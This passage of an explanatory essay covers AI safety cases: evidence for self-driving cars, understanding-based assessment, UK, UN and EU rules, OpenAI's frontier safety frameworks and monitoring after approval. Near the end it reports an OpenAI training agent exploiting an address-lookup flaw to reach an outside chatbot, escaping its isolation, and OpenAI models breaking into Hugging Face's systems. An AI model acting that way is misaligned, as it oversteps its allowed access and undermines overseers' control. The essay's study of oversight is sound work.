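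The best argument for this view is that there is often no alternative. Somebody has to justify the claim that the camera software detects a stop sign, because a checker that relies on the same kind of software has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that self-driving cars need both approaches, but object that the methods don't yet deliver strong assurance. Success on training examples doesn't guarantee success on similar ones, and mathematical guarantees that small changes in an image won't change the answer have so far worked only for relatively simple systems. Interpretability can't yet provide strong assurance either, because researchers can rarely show that nothing overrides a good mechanism.

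Bloomfield and Rushby are right that an approver should look for a simple checker first, because verifying a clock and a map is far easier than verifying a neural network. But their method helps least with distinctions that depend on recognising what someone in the street is doing, as most of the essential distinctions in driving do. For these, an approver has to rely heavily on tests and records of the learned component, which can support only modest claims. The 300 clean trials in A's case put an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest 1 in 1,000 as a rough figure for weak assurance, which would take about 3,000 clean trials.

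### The 2026 proposals and a criticism

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. Separating field data from mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a model works inside, makes it harder for a developer to present one as a substitute for the other. An approver can also easily see gaps, for example when a case has many test results but no field data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the families overlap. Sorting the evidence also doesn't show how much weight it deserves.

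They also point out that many companies build products on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. In A's case, such an update could make claim 3 false without the operator knowing.

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this is becoming less true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent safety case that no person has thought through. They propose two further documents:

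- An **Understanding Basis** explains why the argument holds together, how it rests on evidence, whether its simplifications are true enough for this decision, and where it conflicts with outside knowledge.
- A **Personal Understanding Statement** gives evidence that the decision-maker can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. It also lists what the decision-maker doesn't grasp and whether that matters.

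A prediction test for A's approver could be a single question: what happens to the injury rate if crossing guards become ten times as common? Someone who had read only the summary might say that it stays at 2 per million, but it rises to 11 per million.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working near people, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writing the documents led them to change the system's design as well as the argument. They also devised tests of understanding, but no decision-maker has taken them. The trial shows that people can produce such documents, but it doesn't show whether approvers who use them make better decisions.

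Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of this work proposes a case for a finished model, which amounts to arguing that the model is safe to release because its developers looked for harmful behaviour and didn't find any. In aerospace, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. The case explains which design decisions make the aircraft safe, and testing is only part of it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case for a finished model can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

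Identifying hazards before training helps AI developers because they can still change the training data. If they find a hazard just before release, they may have time only to add a filter. But starting earlier wouldn't give them the confidence that aerospace engineers have. An engineer can calculate how thickening a spar will affect a wing, while an AI developer usually has to train the model to see the effect of changing its training data.

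### What the rules require

**United Kingdom.** In 2022, before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, described three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. An approver could judge the third from injury rates alone. The government proposes the first, and the Department for Transport intends to judge it by how the vehicle behaves. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

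Approval would therefore depend mainly on evidence of understanding, most of it from behavioural tests. Vehicle A would probably fail, because it ignores a signal that the law requires drivers to obey. Outcome evidence becomes important after approval, when the transport secretary must report every year on whether approved vehicles meet the standard and make the roads safer.

The draft principles also state that any comparison with British drivers should use drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a crash comparison like Waymo's wouldn't be enough. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according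 to its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving sets almost the same standard. It also requires manufacturers to present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. Authorities examine the test methods as well as the results. A good injury record would support a safety case but couldn't replace it, and A's manufacturer would still have to explain what happens around crossing guards. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if UN members adopted it.

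**European Union.** The AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants, to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Test results and field data would satisfy this duty. The transparency duty concerns people's understanding of the system. The organisation using it must be able to interpret its output, and the instructions must describe its limitations and the foreseeable conditions in which it becomes risky. A provider could meet both duties with a system that misses an essential distinction, if the system was accurate overall and the instructions disclosed the problem. The Act's separate risk-management duty should cover the serious cases.

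As passed in 2024, the Act leaves most rules for cars to vehicle law, so these duties matter more for a product like Transpara than for A. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. They may therefore not bind every provider yet.

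The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces those risks to meet its duties under the Act and a California law. The framework also covers some models that only staff use, because they might get around human oversight.

OpenAI's safety cases are its own policy. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November, introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.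 Because these practices also cover training, they address part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism.

OpenAI needs different evidence at each stage of a model's development, according to a news report by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI isolates and monitors the model because it doesn't think it can yet depend on the model to behave well. This approach is very close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The relevant evidence at this stage is that the isolation works. Before staff can use the model outside that isolation, it has to pass behavioural tests, some of which replay records of earlier coding work. OpenAI then monitors staff use, which produces a small amount of field data, and reviews that data before releasing its most capable models. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the release.

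OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including the interpretability specialist Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their access could make the safety cases much more credible if they are free to publish unfavourable findings.

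### Keeping the case true after approval

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at a particular time. Monitoring can show when either has changed, but how soon depends on what people measure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track the supporting claims in a case as well as the main one. For a car that must not hit pedestrians, an indicator might count how often the car comes within a metre of one.

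For vehicle A, the natural indicator is the share of miles with a crossing guard in view. Suppose the fleet drives 100,000 miles a week and moves to the school run, where A will injure about one person a week in scenes with a guard. An operator who tracks that share will see claim 4 fail within a day or so, while one who tracks only injuries will have to wait until people are hurt. A may not recognise guards well enough to count them, so the operator would need separate software or people to review a sample of the video.

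Limiting the operating domain, and enforcing the limit with a checker like the clock and map, prevents some changes rather than detecting them. Renewed approval depends on somebody declaring the change. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider specified them at the original assessment, much as the FDA approves change plans in advance. Neither measure helps when the change happens outside the company, such as when a city changes the meaning of a flashing light.

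All three measures work best when failures are small and people can learn from them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the vehicles keep operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This is a good argument for deploying delivery vehicles under close monitoring, but it assumes that people can still repair the fault after the first failure.

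OpenAI's experience shows how much can happen before people step in. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is quick for a training run, but a vehicle at 30 mph travels about 470 metres in 35 seconds. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone couldn't contain its most capable models.

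When a single failure could kill hundreds of people, monitoring for that failure only limits how many times it happens. Engineers therefore design aircraft so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The first fault then usually causes an incident that investigators can study, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet before a second fault combines with it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers of other critical systems could use near misses as early warnings in the same way.

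This protection depends on the near misses having the same cause as the eventual disaster and on the layers failing separately, which is hard to show for learned components. An approver who has no good grounds for believing either needs confidence in the system before it is used at all. A clean record can extend that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference but can't create it. The approver can still refuse to allow the use, or allow it only where a simple checker that engineers fully understand can prevent the catastrophe whatever the learned component does.
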